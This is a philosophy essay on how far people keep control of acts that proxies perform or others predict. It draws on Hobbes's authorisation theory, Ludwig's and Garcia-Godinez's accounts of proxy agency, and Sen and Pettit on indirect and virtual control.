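# Keeping control of one's actions when others perform or predict them

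## What it means for an action to be one's own

Other people can carry out or predict a person's actions. A lawyer can sign a contract in a client's name, and an old friend can predict what someone will order at a restaurant. Philosophers of action and ethicists ask how much control the person keeps over what happens in such cases. The question comes up daily in law and medicine, where people act in one another's names. It also comes up in the debate about free will, where one long-standing worry is that if somebody (traditionally God) already knows what a person will do, the person was never free to do anything else.

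A person has influence over an act if they make some difference to it, and control if what happens follows what they decide or prefer. A proxy is a person, group or system that acts on behalf of another person, called the principal.

Five cases raise the question of what makes an action one's own. An investor gives someone a power of attorney, a document that lets her act in the investor's name, and leaves the buying and selling to her. A doctor treats an unconscious patient who cannot say what he wants. A neighbour repairs an absent homeowner's roof without being asked. Somebody picks an officer's breakfast in order to affect a decision the officer has to make. Someone chooses which boxes to take after another person has filled them according to a prediction of that choice.

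### The standard account of action

Most philosophers start from intention. On the now-standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, an event is a person's action if it is intentional under some description and the person's own reasons caused it in the right way.

A woman turns on the light and so alerts a burglar she doesn't know is there. She meant only to turn on the light. But there was only one event, and since it was intentional under the description "turning on the light", alerting the burglar is also something she did. Alvin Goldman counted two actions here, one generating the other, but on his view too, alerting the burglar is her action. If a guest had stumbled and knocked her against the switch, the burglar would still have been alerted, but nothing she did would have been intentional under any description,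 so alerting him would not have been her action.

In Davidson's early version, a reason is a desire paired with a belief. Someone flips a switch, for example, because she wants to see and believes that the switch will light the room. Michael Bratman and many others since have argued that intentions also play a part, and that no combination of desires and beliefs can replace them. When people plan, they settle today what they will do next month, and the intention then guides what they do. A principal who signs a power of attorney is planning in this sense, except that someone else will carry out the plan.

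The account's hardest problem is explaining what "in the right way" means. Davidson imagined a climber who intends to loosen his grip on a rope to rid himself of another man's weight. The intention so unnerves him that his hand loosens by itself. His intention has caused the movement he intended, but he has not acted. Roderick Chisholm described a nephew who drives to his uncle's house to murder him for the inheritance and on the way accidentally kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The nephew does act, since he is driving, but he does not kill his uncle intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out the right way in causal terms, though philosophers have since proposed various repairs.

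Both stories are relevant to proxies. A person may want an outcome and get it, and the desire may even help cause it, without the person bringing it about intentionally. It also matters how the desire leads to the outcome, and when a proxy is involved, that process includes another mind.

Some philosophers reject the standard account and hold that agents themselves, not their states of mind, cause actions. Critics answer that this does not explain what an agent's control consists in. David Velleman objected that an account built from desires and beliefs leaves the agent out, since a person can always disown the desire that moved them. Alfred Mele replied that someone who acts on a disowned desire still takes part in the action, though defectively. Mele seems right. A smoker who despises the craving still lights the cigarette, whether or not he governs himself well in doing so.

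### Doing something and having it done

Ludwig (2017) points out in *Proxy Agency* that nobody can butter their bread by having another person butter it. Someone who asks a friend to do it does cause the bread to have butter on it, but "butter", like many everyday verbs, applies only to a person who brings about the result without another agent in between.

If a homeowner gives a proxy power of attorney and the proxy signs the sale papers, the owner has sold the house. On Ludwig's analysis, this is possible because a sale exists only where the people involved accept certain acts as having a certain standing. The owner's authorisation, which gives the proxy power to act in the owner's name within limits, is part of what makes the signature a sale. No agreement of that kind makes a friend's knife work one's own.

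The rule that physical acts stay with the person who performs them and official acts pass to the principal has exceptions. Police officers make arrests on behalf of citizens, but the officer is still the one who arrests the suspect. Likewise, when legislators vote on a bill, the people who elected them do not thereby vote on it. *Agency in Compound Action* (Ma, 2021) quotes the legal scholar Sanford Kadish, who listed marrying, being drunk and disorderly, and escaping from prison among the things that people can only do in person. Kadish attributed this to the meanings of the words. Some jurisdictions allow marriage by proxy, however, so the meaning of "marrying", at least, seems to shift with the law.

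Acting through people also differs from acting through tools. Ma argues that someone who squashes cans by pulling a machine's lever extends their own agency, because the machine has none. Human helpers have agency of their own, in varying amounts. Ma takes up Anscombe's example of a gardener who pumps water to a house after someone has poisoned the supply. If the gardener doesn't know about the poison, he is only pumping, and the poisoner is acting through him. Ma holds that the gardener's own agency still stops at the pumping if he knows about the poison but cares only about his wages. A secretary who works out how to get her boss what he wants contributes more of her own agency than one who follows his instructions step by step.

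Ma's verdict on the indifferent gardener concerns what he intends. Few people would think that it clears him of blame.

### Four questions about one act

Four questions about an action are easily confused: whose act it is, who could have made it go otherwise, who is responsible for it, and who feels that they did it. Suppose a woman gives an estate agent power of attorney to sell her house and goes abroad. Both know that the cellar floods, and neither tells the bidders. While she is asleep, the agent chooses between two bidders and signs. She has sold the house, but only he could have chosen the other bidder that night. Both are to blame for not disclosing the flooding, though only he feels that he has just done something.

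An act is a person's own if it is attributed to them, meaning that it counts as theirs for moral or legal purposes, whether or not they influenced it. Acting in a person's name is not enough to make the act theirs. When a court appoints a guardian who trades a child's assets, the guardian acts in the child's name but without the child's authorisation, and as Ludwig notes, nobody says that the child bought or sold anything.

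Attribution and responsibility can differ in several ways. *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) argues that an employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence even though the negligent act remains the employee's own, much as a dog's owner may have to pay for damage the dog does. The paper also separates blame from the duty to compensate, using the case of a seller and an estate agent who sell a defective house. They share the blame if both knew or ought to have known of the defect, because both intentionally took part in the sale. The duty to compensate depends on authorship. The seller owes compensation if the agent stayed within their powers. If the agent exceeded those powers, the agent owes it, though the seller may still be liable for poor supervision.

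Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that a full theory of responsibility needs all three of these notions. Attributability in Shoemaker's sense is a form of moral responsibility, so it differs from attribution, which concerns only whose act an event counts as.

Control is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out one common view, that a person controls an act if they could have done otherwise. Hume and later G. E. Moore took "could have" to mean that the person would have acted differently if they had chosen differently. Compulsion is a problem for this account. It may be true that someone with an overwhelming urge would have refrained if they had chosen to, yet the urge seems to leave them unable to refrain.

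A person has direct control over a choice when she makes it herself. She has indirect control when others, such as a proxy, do what she would have chosen, and do it because she would have chosen it. The woman abroad had direct control over whether to put the house up for sale. She had indirect control over who bought it if the agent chose the bidder she would have chosen, and did so for that reason. Philosophers disagree about whether indirect control counts as control.

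Responsibility may not require the power to do otherwise. In an example Harry Frankfurt published in 1969, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, and is ready to interfere with Jones's deliberation if Jones shows any sign of not performing it. Jones shows no such sign, so Black does not interfere, and Jones acts for his own reasons. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted on his own.

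Psychologists call the feeling of having done something the sense of agency, and this feeling can be mistaken. Daniel Wegner collected cases in which people felt they controlled events they did not control, or failed to recognise their own actions, and concluded that conscious intentions precede actions without causing them. Critics reply that the feeling can sometimes mislead even if intentions normally cause actions, which seems a sufficient answer.

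A rival explanation traces the feeling of agency to the control of movement. The motor system uses copies of its own commands to predict how the body will move, then compares the predictions with sensory feedback, and a match produces the feeling. If this is even partly right, a principal could hardly have the feeling about a proxy's act, because her motor system issued no command. She can only judge, usually afterwards, that the act was hers. Several psychologists and philosophers distinguish such judgments from the basic feeling and consider them more open to bias.

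### Hidden, told and used predictions

Black has to know what Jones will do. How someone could know another person's choice in advance, and what they do with that knowledge, make a large difference to the person choosing.

If the friend in the restaurant writes down what the diner will order and puts the note in her pocket, she has made a hidden prediction, which is one the diner hasn't been told. If she reads it out before the waiter comes, it is a told prediction, and the diner can take it into account. He may order something else just to prove her wrong. She could also use a prediction to affect his choice. If she wants him to have the fish and foresees that he will order whatever the waiter praises, she can ask the waiter to praise the fish. This is steering, which means choosing what to do to a person in order to bring about a particular decision by them.

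A used prediction is often hidden as well, since a diner who knew that someone had spoken to the waiter might discount the praise. Whoever filled the chooser's boxes also acted on a prediction, but did so to decide what to put in them, not to change the choice. That prediction is hidden from the chooser, who knows that it exists but not what it is.

Predictions also differ in whether they can be wrong. The friend is fallible, so she could be wrong tonight even if she has been right every evening for a year. An infallible predictor could not be wrong, which is a much stronger condition than having a perfect record. Such predictors are found mainly in theology and thought experiments.

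Critics of Frankfurt's example questioned how Black can be certain what Jones will do. If Black is certain because something already in place causally guarantees Jones's action, philosophers who think such a guarantee rules out responsibility will not grant that Jones is responsible. If nothing guarantees it, Black could be mistaken, and Jones may have been able to do otherwise.

Frankfurt later answered that something can make an action unavoidable without bringing it about, and that the missing alternatives are irrelevant when someone acts for his own reasons. Whether or not he is right, the critics' argument suggests that when Black is certain what Jones will do, any threat to Jones's freedom comes from the guarantee that he will do it, which would exist even if Black didn't know about it.

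### Five views of control

Philosophers who agree on all these distinctions can still disagree about when a person keeps control. One view is that an act is a person's own if they authorised it, whoever performs it. A second is that a person keeps control if the outcome tracks their preference, so that a different preference would have led to a different outcome, no matter who decides. A third, stricter view is that people must make the decision themselves, so even a perfectly faithful proxy is no substitute. A fourth is that people control whatever repeats or predicts their reasoning, because their decision settles what the copy or the prediction turns out to be. A fifth is that prediction itself takes control away, because if somebody already knows what a person will choose, the choosing no longer decides anything.

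## The view that an act is yours if you authorised it

Thomas Hobbes gave this view its classic statement in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*. He took his terms from the theatre. Someone who speaks or acts for another person is an "actor", and if the other person owns what the actor says and does, that person is its "author". Hobbes took seriously the comparison with owning property. Just as the owner of a field has a right over the field, the author of an action has a right to do it, which Hobbes called "authority". An actor who makes an agreement by authority therefore binds the author as if the author had made it himself.

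An actor's authority goes as far as the author's commission, "but no further". The author does not have to keep an agreement that the actor made against or beyond the author's instructions, and anyone who deals with an actor without checking his authority does so at his own risk. If the actor only pretended to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone.

Children and the insane can have guardians who act for them, but Hobbes denied that they can be authors, because they lack the use of reason. Whoever has the right to govern them gives the guardian authority. The guardian's acts become theirs only if they later gain or recover their reason and judge those acts reasonable. Hobbes treated a bridge in much the same way. An overseer can act for the bridge, but his authority comes from its owners, because a bridge cannot authorise anyone.

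### How a proxy's act becomes the principal's

Hobbes did not explain how one person's signature can count as another person's act. Ludwig starts his explanation with chess, where a piece of wood is a king only because the players accept it as one and move it by the rules. Roles such as judge or professor also depend on people accepting them, and Ludwig thinks a proxy holds a role of this kind.

His simplest case is a group that agrees on a message and picks a spokesperson to deliver it. Several things have to be in place:

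1. The group and its audience accept, at least tacitly, that groups can make announcements in this way.
2. The group puts a particular person in the role and gives her the message.
3. She delivers it where the audience can recognise that she is speaking as spokesperson.
4. What she delivers is the message the group authorised.

When a spokesperson reads out her group's authorised statement at a press conference, the group has announced something and committed itself to it. The group has announced nothing if she reads the statement to her husband over dinner, and any promise of her own that she adds at the press conference is not the group's.

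On this account, authorising the announcement is part of making it, as well as a cause of it. When people form a ring around a house, each of them does part of surrounding it. Similarly, the people who appoint and instruct the spokesperson do part of the announcing, and she takes the last step.

This is why Ludwig thinks distance does not break the principal's connection with the act. A proxy may have authority to appoint other proxies, who appoint others in turn. Each appointment adds a causal step between the original principal and the act, but all the appointments rest on the first authorisation. People who join an old organisation authorise its existing proxies by joining, much as someone can accept a contract without reading the fine print. Ludwig accepts that a group can therefore do something without all its members knowing about it.

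### Three trades by one agent

Ludwig's example of a proxy with discretion is an investor's agent. Suppose the agent's power of attorney lets her trade listed shares but forbids her to borrow. In March she sells the investor's shipping shares, as he expected. In April she buys shares in a Danish pump maker he has never heard of. In May she borrows money in his name to buy more of them.

The March and April trades are his. Ludwig holds that the investor counts as buying and selling, and that he intentionally handles his investments through an agent but does not intentionally make the particular trades. That is plainly right about the pump maker, and also right about the shipping shares, since expecting a sale is different from intending it. If he had told the agent to sell them, he would have sold them intentionally, like the group that wrote its spokesperson's message.

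Like the woman who alerted the burglar by turning on the light, the investor did something he did not mean to do. But she moved the switch herself, whereas someone else picked the pump maker.

The May loan is outside the mandate, so on Hobbes's and Ludwig's accounts the investor did not take it out. An unwise loan within the mandate would still have been the investor's. Edlich and Vandieken point out in *Acting on Behalf of Another* that a lawyer can bind a client to a contract that everyone later agrees the lawyer should not have signed. But if the client authorised one specific agreement and the lawyer signs a different one, the signature has no effect. The April share purchase was within the mandate, so the investor still bought those shares even if the pump maker goes bankrupt in June.

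The limits of a mandate are often unstated. *Avatars as Proxies* (Sweeney 2023) gives the example of Bill, who sends John to vote for him at a council meeting, where John picks a fight. The vote counts as Bill's act, but the fight is John's own, even though nobody stated this limit beforehand.

The April purchase is the investor's and the loan isn't, because attribution depends on what he authorised. His influence over the two doesn't explain the difference. He chose neither the pump maker nor the loan, and neither trade would have happened if he had never appointed the agent. If anything, he had tried to exert more influence over the loan, since he had forbidden it.

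A defender of the view can answer that this overlooks why people appoint agents. The investor wants his agent to find companies he would never have thought of. If she bought only what he would have bought, she would be no better at investing than he is. He controls the arrangement, meaning who acts for him, with what property and within what limits. Garcia-Godinez likewise thinks that acting by proxy is valuable because it expands what both parties can do autonomously. This seems to be the best case for the view, and it covers much of what people ask of lawyers and brokers, but it assumes that the investor keeps control of the arrangement.

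### Can someone kill by proxy?

Garcia-Godinez argues that authorisation is more than permission. A permission lifts a restriction, so a guest who has permission to enter a house is not trespassing. But the guest can't sell the house, because that requires a normative power, the ability to change who owns or owes what. On Garcia-Godinez's account, a seller who authorises an estate agent transfers this power to the agent. The sale then has two parts, the authorisation, which the seller intentionally performs, and its execution, which the agent intentionally performs.

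Authorisation is necessary but not sufficient for an agent's sale to count as the seller's act, because the agent also has to stay within the power the seller granted. People also cannot grant a power they lack, so someone who does not own a house cannot authorise an agent to sell it.

Garcia-Godinez concludes that if someone orders Brian to kill Scott and Brian does it, the person who gave the order has not killed Scott by proxy, because nobody can authorise a crime. He grants that a mafia boss can "authorise" a hitman in some sense, but compares this to one player in a board game authorising another to buy a country, since nobody owns a country when the game is over.

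Under an older, looser idea of authorisation, the boss does authorise the killing. In the seminar notes *Authorization* (Pomona College, 2013), Michael Green separates two things authorising can do. If Green authorises Charley to enter his house, Charley acts on Green's right to enter. If Green plots a crime with someone, neither has a right to lend, but each can own what the other does and share responsibility for it. Hobbes also thought that wrongful acts could have authors. He held that if an actor has covenanted to obey, and the author commands something against the law of nature, the author breaks that law and the actor doesn't.

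Garcia-Godinez also states his reason too broadly. He writes that an immoral or unlawful act cannot be legitimately authorised, but he counts the knowing sale of a defective house through an estate agent as a proxy action. These claims are consistent if authorisation depends only on whether the authoriser has the power she tries to pass on. The seller has the power to sell her house, even if she shouldn't sell it this way, whereas a private person has no power over Scott's life to give to Brian.

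On that reading, Garcia-Godinez is right that the order gives Brian no new standing. The person who gave the order can still be connected to the killing, and Garcia-Godinez allows for this by treating complicity in wrongdoing as a separate relation.

Someone who orders a killing may also have a great deal of control over it. They pick the victim, and if Brian is obedient, that person dies. The investor did authorise the purchase of the pump maker, but he had much less control over it.

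Saba Bazargan-Forward's theory of responsibility covers such orders without any transfer of power. As Payton (2024) summarises it, acting involves deciding what to do and carrying out the decision, which different people can do. When one person has another carry out a decision, the first person's reasons affect whether the second may do so, and what doing so shows about the second person's character. Bazargan-Forward (2022), in *Establishing a Division of Agential Labor*, argues that people can set up this division by promises, agreements or even requests, which do not bind anyone.

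Payton questions whether the person who carries out a decision literally acts on the reasons of the person who made it. Garcia-Godinez objects that the model fits only masters and servants, because proxies have their own reasons. For example, a company may announce a policy to please its shareholders, while its spokesperson announces it because that is her job.

The investor's agent is even harder to fit into the model, because she makes most of the decisions as well as carrying them out. She chose pumps after the investor decided to have his money managed. If responsibility goes with deciding, he seems to have little responsibility for that particular purchase, even though it is his.

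### Uriah and the widow

Hobbes used his theory of authors and actors to explain the state. In the second part of *Leviathan*, people create a commonwealth by agreeing with one another to let one man or assembly represent them all, and to accept whatever this sovereign does as their own act. The agreement also binds those who voted against the sovereign, and nobody can withdraw from it without the sovereign's permission. A subject whom the sovereign punishes for trying to depose him is the "author of his own punishment". Hobbes concluded that subjects cannot accuse the sovereign of injustice, because they are the authors of everything he does.

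The theory was new in *Leviathan*. Orwin (1975) notes in *On the Sovereign Authorization* that showing how it improves on Hobbes's earlier versions "has not proved easy" for commentators.

Hobbes applied the view even to a very hard case. In the Bible, King David sleeps with the wife of Uriah, one of his soldiers, and she becomes pregnant. David sends Uriah back to the army with a letter telling its commander to put Uriah where the fighting is fiercest and then pull back from him, and Uriah is killed. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that David wronged God but did Uriah no injury, because Uriah himself had given David the right to do as he pleased.

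Green's later notes, *The Liberty of Subjects* (Pomona College, 2018), set out the reasoning. Subjects own what the sovereign does because they authorised it, and nobody can do an injustice to himself. So when David sent Uriah to the front to die, it was as if Uriah had ordered himself there, which would be no injustice. Schrock (2012), in *King David and Uriah the Hittite*, observes that Hobbes leaves the punishment of wicked sovereigns entirely to God, so they are not accountable to their subjects.

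The main objection to treating authorisation as a form of control is that Uriah would then have controlled his own murder. He could not change the order or withdraw the authority behind it.

In Hobbes's theory, subjects authorise the sovereign's acts only "in those things which concern the common peace and safety", and covering up an affair hardly concerns either. But Hobbes made the sovereign the judge of what peace requires, and a limit gives a principal little protection if the proxy decides what it means. Hobbes also held that subjects keep the right to defend their lives and owe the state nothing once it stops protecting them. Uriah would therefore have had the right to run away if he had known what was in the letter. Running might have saved him, but it would not have given him any say over what David ordered.

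Green suggests that Hobbes's subjects take ownership of what the sovereign does without lending the sovereign any right to do it. This would solve a puzzle about the social contract, because subjects who have already given up their rights have none left to lend. But it does not help with control, because owning an act would then require even less of a say in it.

Garcia-Godinez could reply that Uriah never authorised the killing, because nobody can authorise the killing of an innocent man. Hobbes would not have accepted this. He believed that before there are states everyone has a right to everything, so Uriah had the right that he supposedly gave to David. Garcia-Godinez also thinks that only a "democratic" constitution lets a state authorise others to act for it.

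The problem also arises with legal acts. Suppose a widow signs a paper that gives her nephew power over all her property for the rest of her life, and she can't withdraw it. Ten years later he sells her house despite her objections. She had the power to sell the house and gave it to him, he has stayed within it, and the buyer has checked the papers. On both Ludwig's and Garcia-Godinez's accounts, she has sold her house, yet she had no influence over the sale.

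A court might refuse to enforce such a document, but it would then be adding a protection that authorisation itself does not include.

The widow did make a choice ten years ago, and the sale followed from it. But she can't change her mind when the time for the sale comes, and that seems to be the control she has lost. We don't usually think people lose control by planning ahead, since someone who plans in May to sell her house in June can still change her mind in June.

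### Limits, instructions and the power to revoke

Unlike the widow's, most real mandates cover only certain matters and come with instructions, and the principal can end them. Perhaps these features, rather than the authorisation itself, give the principal control.

A principal can rule out some acts by setting limits on what the agent may do. The investor forbade borrowing, so taking out the May loan was not his act. Within those limits, though, the agent could buy whatever she liked.

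Limits also depend on other people knowing about them. Garcia-Godinez imagines a company that lets its spokesperson talk about a new product and later forbids her to disclose the price. She does not hear of the change and announces the price. He thinks the company could argue that it is not liable for any harm because she exceeded her amended authority. Hobbes, who put the risk on anyone who failed to check an actor's authority, would probably have agreed.

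Ludwig's account makes this less clear. Her words count as an announcement by the company partly because the audience accepts her, and the audience had good reason to do so. The price is now public regardless of what a court decides about liability.

A person can make a choice by instructing someone else to carry it out. If the investor tells his agent to sell the shipping shares on Monday, and she does so because he told her to, he decided that sale. But Edlich and Vandieken argue that a representative can act on someone's behalf without following that person's wishes. How far those wishes bind the representative depends on the arrangement. If the investor's instructions are only advisory, the agent can make a trade in his name that he told her not to make.

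Edlich and Vandieken think that representatives usually replace the people they represent. While a lawyer is in charge of a client's property, the lawyer can sell it and the client can't. The client can regain that power only by withdrawing the authorisation. They add that the degree of replacement varies and that clients sometimes keep important powers. But where the replacement is complete, people who appoint a representative lose direct control, and their main remaining influence is the power to revoke the authorisation.

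That influence can be considerable. If the investor reads about the pump maker in April and keeps his agent when he could dismiss her that afternoon, he has some influence over what she buys next. The agent may also be more careful if she knows he can dismiss her. So the strongest version of the authorisation view applies to mandates that the principal can limit and end. It explains why the investor is better off than the widow, although both signed away the decisions.

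Even so, revoking a mandate does not undo a trade the agent has already made. The power to revoke is also of little use to a principal who is asleep or doesn't know what the agent is about to do.

Political theorists face a similar problem with elections. In *Acting Through Others*, Maliks (2009) reports that democratic theorists often think citizens exercise real political agency only when they vote. He defends a view he finds in Kant, that people can act through their representatives. Otherwise, he argues, representative government would only be a way to select elites periodically. If he is right, something besides the vote must connect citizens with what their representatives do between elections.

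A speaker at the Czech Academy of Sciences raised a related question about individual proxies, such as a person who votes on behalf of a sick colleague or bids for a client at an auction. The speaker argued that in some cases the proxy extends the agency of the person represented, who really has acted through the proxy, while in others the proxy only represents them. The speaker also asked what a proxy must do to keep the person represented from being alienated from the act.

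Part of the answer is presumably that the proxy must pay attention to what the principal wants. A bidder who knows that her client loves clocks and hates vases can choose not to bid on the vases, even if his only instruction was to spend a thousand pounds.

A proxy often does not know what the principal would do. Sweeney, whose main concern is computer avatars that might one day act for people online, points out that the proxy may have to decide anyway. The principal is still responsible for the result, and may have to answer for something they would never have done. They can dismiss the proxy for guessing wrong, but only afterwards.

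## The view that you keep control if the outcome follows your preference

The widow's nephew sold a house that she wanted to keep. She had authorised the sale, so the sale was her act, but her wishes made no difference to it. On the second view, that is why she had no control. People control what others do for them when the outcome follows their preference, no matter who decides.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, defended this idea of liberty in a 1983 paper, *Liberty and Social Choice*. In one of his examples, doctors follow an unconscious patient's preference not to have a certain treatment, although they think he is less likely to recover without it. Sen thinks this serves the patient's liberty, even though the patient does nothing. "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate," he wrote. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, explains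 that by "control" Sen meant only direct control. The patient has indirect control, because the doctors are following his preference.

Pettit, a philosopher who has developed Sen's view, takes a preference to be a disposition to choose, so an unconscious man can have one even though he isn't choosing anything. The patient has a preference against the treatment now because he would refuse it if someone could wake him and ask. The disposition has to be his own. If the doctors went by what he would choose if he were braver, they would give him no power over his treatment.

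### Getting what you want because you want it

Suppose a hospital kitchen serves soup on cold days and salad on warm days, and one patient wants the same meals in the same weather. He always gets what he wants, but the kitchen chooses by the weather, so if he had wanted salad on a cold day, he would still have got soup.

Pettit's first condition rules out such cases. People have indirect control only if they get what they prefer because they prefer it. The helper's motives can vary. A helper may listen to what the person says now, follow instructions from years ago, or guess what the person wants and fear dismissal if the guess is wrong.

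The second condition, content-independence, is that the person would get whichever option they preferred. Pettit supports it with an argument that goes back to Isaiah Berlin. If getting what you happen to want were enough for freedom, a prisoner could free himself by learning to prefer his cell.

Sen accepts this condition. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, he argues that authoritarian guardians would violate a woman's freedom by ordering her to go out for the evening, even if she would have chosen to go out anyway. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) argues that a shopper also loses some freedom if every product except the one she was going to buy becomes unavailable. Standard consumer theory says she loses nothing, but Sen thinks the loss is real if freedom matters for its own sake.

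Pettit adds a third condition, context-independence, which Sen had not stated. A person's preference must decide the outcome without depending on anyone's goodwill. Pettit imagines an oil-rich potentate who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poorest subjects. He pays for food, teachers, subsidised helicopters and treatment in the best foreign hospitals. Nobody has to accept any of it, so the second condition may well hold. But the subjects can choose these things only because he feels like offering them.

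The argument for this condition parallels the one about the prisoner. If depending on favour didn't matter, people whose masters interfered with them could make themselves free by learning to flatter those masters, or by becoming less bothered by having to flatter them.

### Four helpers

A man who cannot leave his bed falls asleep early each evening, and someone else then decides whether to leave his window open. Call an open window A and a closed one B. Let *p* be the man's preference, which is either A or B. Let *w* be what the helper wants, which might be to please him, to have the window open, or to have it closed. The outcome, *o*(*p*, *w*), may depend on either or both. Pettit's conditions then amount to this:

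*o*(*p*, *w*) = *p*, for every *p* and every *w*.

The man has two possible preferences and the helper might want any of three things, so there are six cases, and the man must get what he prefers in all of them. Content-independence requires this for both preferences while the helper's wishes stay the same. Context-independence extends the requirement to everything else the helper might want. Each case concerns what would happen if nothing except *p* or *w* were different, so the kitchen that goes by the weather does not qualify.

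| Helper | Because he prefers it? | Whichever he prefers? | Whatever the helper wants? | Cases in which he gets his way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who always opens the window | No | No | No | 3 of 6 |
| A loyal nurse | Yes | Yes | Only if someone would stop her overruling him | 4 of 6 from loyalty alone |
| A kindly master | Yes | Yes | No | 4 of 6 |
| A manager he can dismiss | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the threat works | 6 of 6 at best |

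The first helper opens the window every night, so the man gets his way in the three cases where he wants it open, but only by luck.

The nurse believes in fresh air but closes the window when the patient wants it closed. If she stopped being loyal and began to please herself, he would get his way only when she happened to want the same thing. The kindly master's servant is in the same position. Comparing the nurse to the master may seem unfair, because her employer can stop her from overruling a patient, whereas nobody can stop the master. Pettit allows for this difference, since he thinks that independence from others' favour comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is for them to impose their will.

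The manager may not care about the man. She would like the window open, but she keeps it closed because he might dismiss her if he woke up cold. If the threat works, he has more control with her than with the nurse or the master, even though they are fonder of him.

Sen's patient can't threaten anyone while he is unconscious. If the doctors are free to ignore his wishes, he is in the position of the kindly master's servant, unless a relative or a court would make them comply. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) discusses this kind of protection and defends republicanism, the view that people are free when no master has the power to interfere with them at will. Republicans disagree about whether people must restrain the powerful themselves, or whether allies and laws can do it for them. The patient's indirect control can satisfy Pettit's third condition only if allies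 and laws count.

A man who likes fresh air can rely on the first helper more than on the master, because the window will be open whatever mood the helper is in. Pettit asks whether this kind of security might be all that matters. He answers that anyone who can stop people from opting out of a benefit can presumably also stop them from opting in, so they would still have to keep that person's goodwill. His answer seems doubtful if the window has rusted open, since nobody then has power over it. But the man would still have no control over the window, because it would stay open even if he wanted it closed.

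### Letting an arrangement run

People rarely give new instructions every night. Suppose everyone in the house closes the windows at ten by custom. The man likes this and leaves the custom alone, but if people began leaving his window open, he would complain and, if necessary, move. Pettit calls this virtual control. A person has it when they leave an arrangement in place because it serves their preference, and would revise it if it stopped doing so.

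*Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* (Pettit, 2009) treats the distinction between active and virtual control as separate from the one between direct and indirect control. A woman who walks to work out of habit, and would turn back if she found herself on the wrong street, has virtual control over her route even though nobody else is involved. A man who tells the nurse each evening what to do with the window has active but indirect control over it.

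The helpers need not know that the man would leave if they stopped closing the windows. They might be closing them for another resident with the same tastes. Pettit thinks the man can still have virtual control, provided that he goes along with the custom only because it gives him what he wants.

Pettit finds a similar kind of control in democratic government. A government may respect citizens' preferences because it fears their reaction, or because activists press it to do so. Rules may also expose ministers to the effects of their own laws, so that ministers protect citizens' interests by protecting their own. In the last two cases, citizens have control only if they accept the activists or the rules because of this effect on the government. Pettit describes the resulting control as modest and collective.

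The person can also be partly unaware, since he does not have to know about each act. The man is asleep at ten and may never find out that the cook closed the window on Tuesday. But he can hardly accept an arrangement because it serves him unless he has some idea that it exists.

Suppose he thinks his window closes by itself, when in fact someone closes it. He has not accepted any custom. He would still notice if the person stopped, because he would wake up cold, and he would then ask someone to close the window. That gives him some power over later nights, but it doesn't connect tonight's closed window with his preference unless whoever closes it is thinking of him. If he slept too soundly to notice the cold and nobody told him, he would lose even that power. So it seems that a person can have virtual control without knowing what others do, provided he knows roughly how things are arranged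 and would find out if they went wrong.

Virtual control also requires time to notice and correct a failure. Someone who learns from one cold night that the custom has lapsed loses little, but a patient who wakes to find that the doctors have operated on him can no longer change anything that matters. For a single irreversible act, the helpers have to follow the person's preference the first time.

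### Cohen's two charges

The philosopher G. A. Cohen made two objections to Sen that are in tension with each other. Sen thinks societies should judge how well people live by their capabilities, meaning what they are free to do and be. In 1993 Cohen replied that this was an "athletic" picture of a good life, as though benefits counted only when people won them by their own choices and efforts. He argued that people also do well because others look after them.

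Pettit answers that Cohen misunderstood the kind of freedom Sen meant. Sen wants people's preferences to settle what happens, and other people's work can bring that about. In Sen's own example, he does not want to be mugged, so the police serve his liberty by preventing street crime, even though he does none of the policing himself.

This answers the charge that Sen expects people to be always active. Cohen could still plausibly say that some benefits have nothing to do with freedom, since being fed makes a baby better off whether or not its preferences decided anything. But this point about well-being gives no reason to think that the baby controlled the feeding, or that the unconscious patient did not control his treatment.

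Cohen's other, more damaging charge, as Pettit reports it, is that Sen finds indirect freedom where people merely happen to get what they want (*Amartya Sen's Unequal World*, 1994). If the police patrol a street for reasons of their own, a resident who dislikes crime is lucky, like the patient who wants soup on cold days.

Pettit thinks the charge against Sen does not apply to the police example, though he does not try to defend Sen against it in general. Citizens share the wish to be safe, and the police act because of it. If the police stopped responding to that wish, the citizens would force them to change.

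That reply works for the citizens as a group, but it is much less convincing for any one of them. If one resident enjoys street fights and would rather the police stayed away, they will come anyway. And if a resident who now welcomes the patrols changed his mind while everyone else's opinion stayed the same, the patrols would continue. His preference therefore fails the test of content-independence. The citizens may have indirect control over policing as a group, but a single citizen who gets the policing he wants is only lucky that the others agree with him.

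The doctors in Sen's other example follow one man's preference, and would have given him the treatment if he had wanted it. This makes the patient's case a much better example of indirect control than the case of the police.

### How secure does control have to be?

Sen did not adopt Pettit's third condition. In his reply to Pettit in *Symposium on Amartya Sen's philosophy* (2001), he compared three situations. Qizilbash recounts them in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*. In the first, a disabled woman has no help and can't leave her house. In the second, volunteers always help her because of their goodwill, so she can go out whenever she likes. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Sen counts her as free to move about in the second and third situations. On the republican view, she is unfree in the first and second, although her days in those two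 situations are completely different.

Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, is a strong example for Pettit's view. Her husband lets her do almost anything that society then allowed a wife, though he forbids her macaroons. But he can withdraw his permission whenever he likes, and Pettit thinks that is enough to make her unfree.

Qizilbash suggests that Sen can explain part of what is wrong with dependence without adding a condition to freedom. If the disabled woman can't keep her self-respect while she relies on volunteers, she lacks a capability that she would have with servants, even though she goes out just as often. This explanation works only where dependence hurts a person's self-respect. A woman who took the volunteers for granted could keep her self-respect, but she would still lose her outings if they lost interest.

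Another objection is that nobody could ever satisfy the third condition. In 2017 the philosopher Thomas Simpson argued that everyone is at the mercy of other people who could join forces against them. The customers in a café could band together to throw out the next person who walks in, and only their restraint prevents it. Republicans do not think that a powerful person's self-restraint makes anyone else free, so Simpson concluded that their view implies nobody is free.

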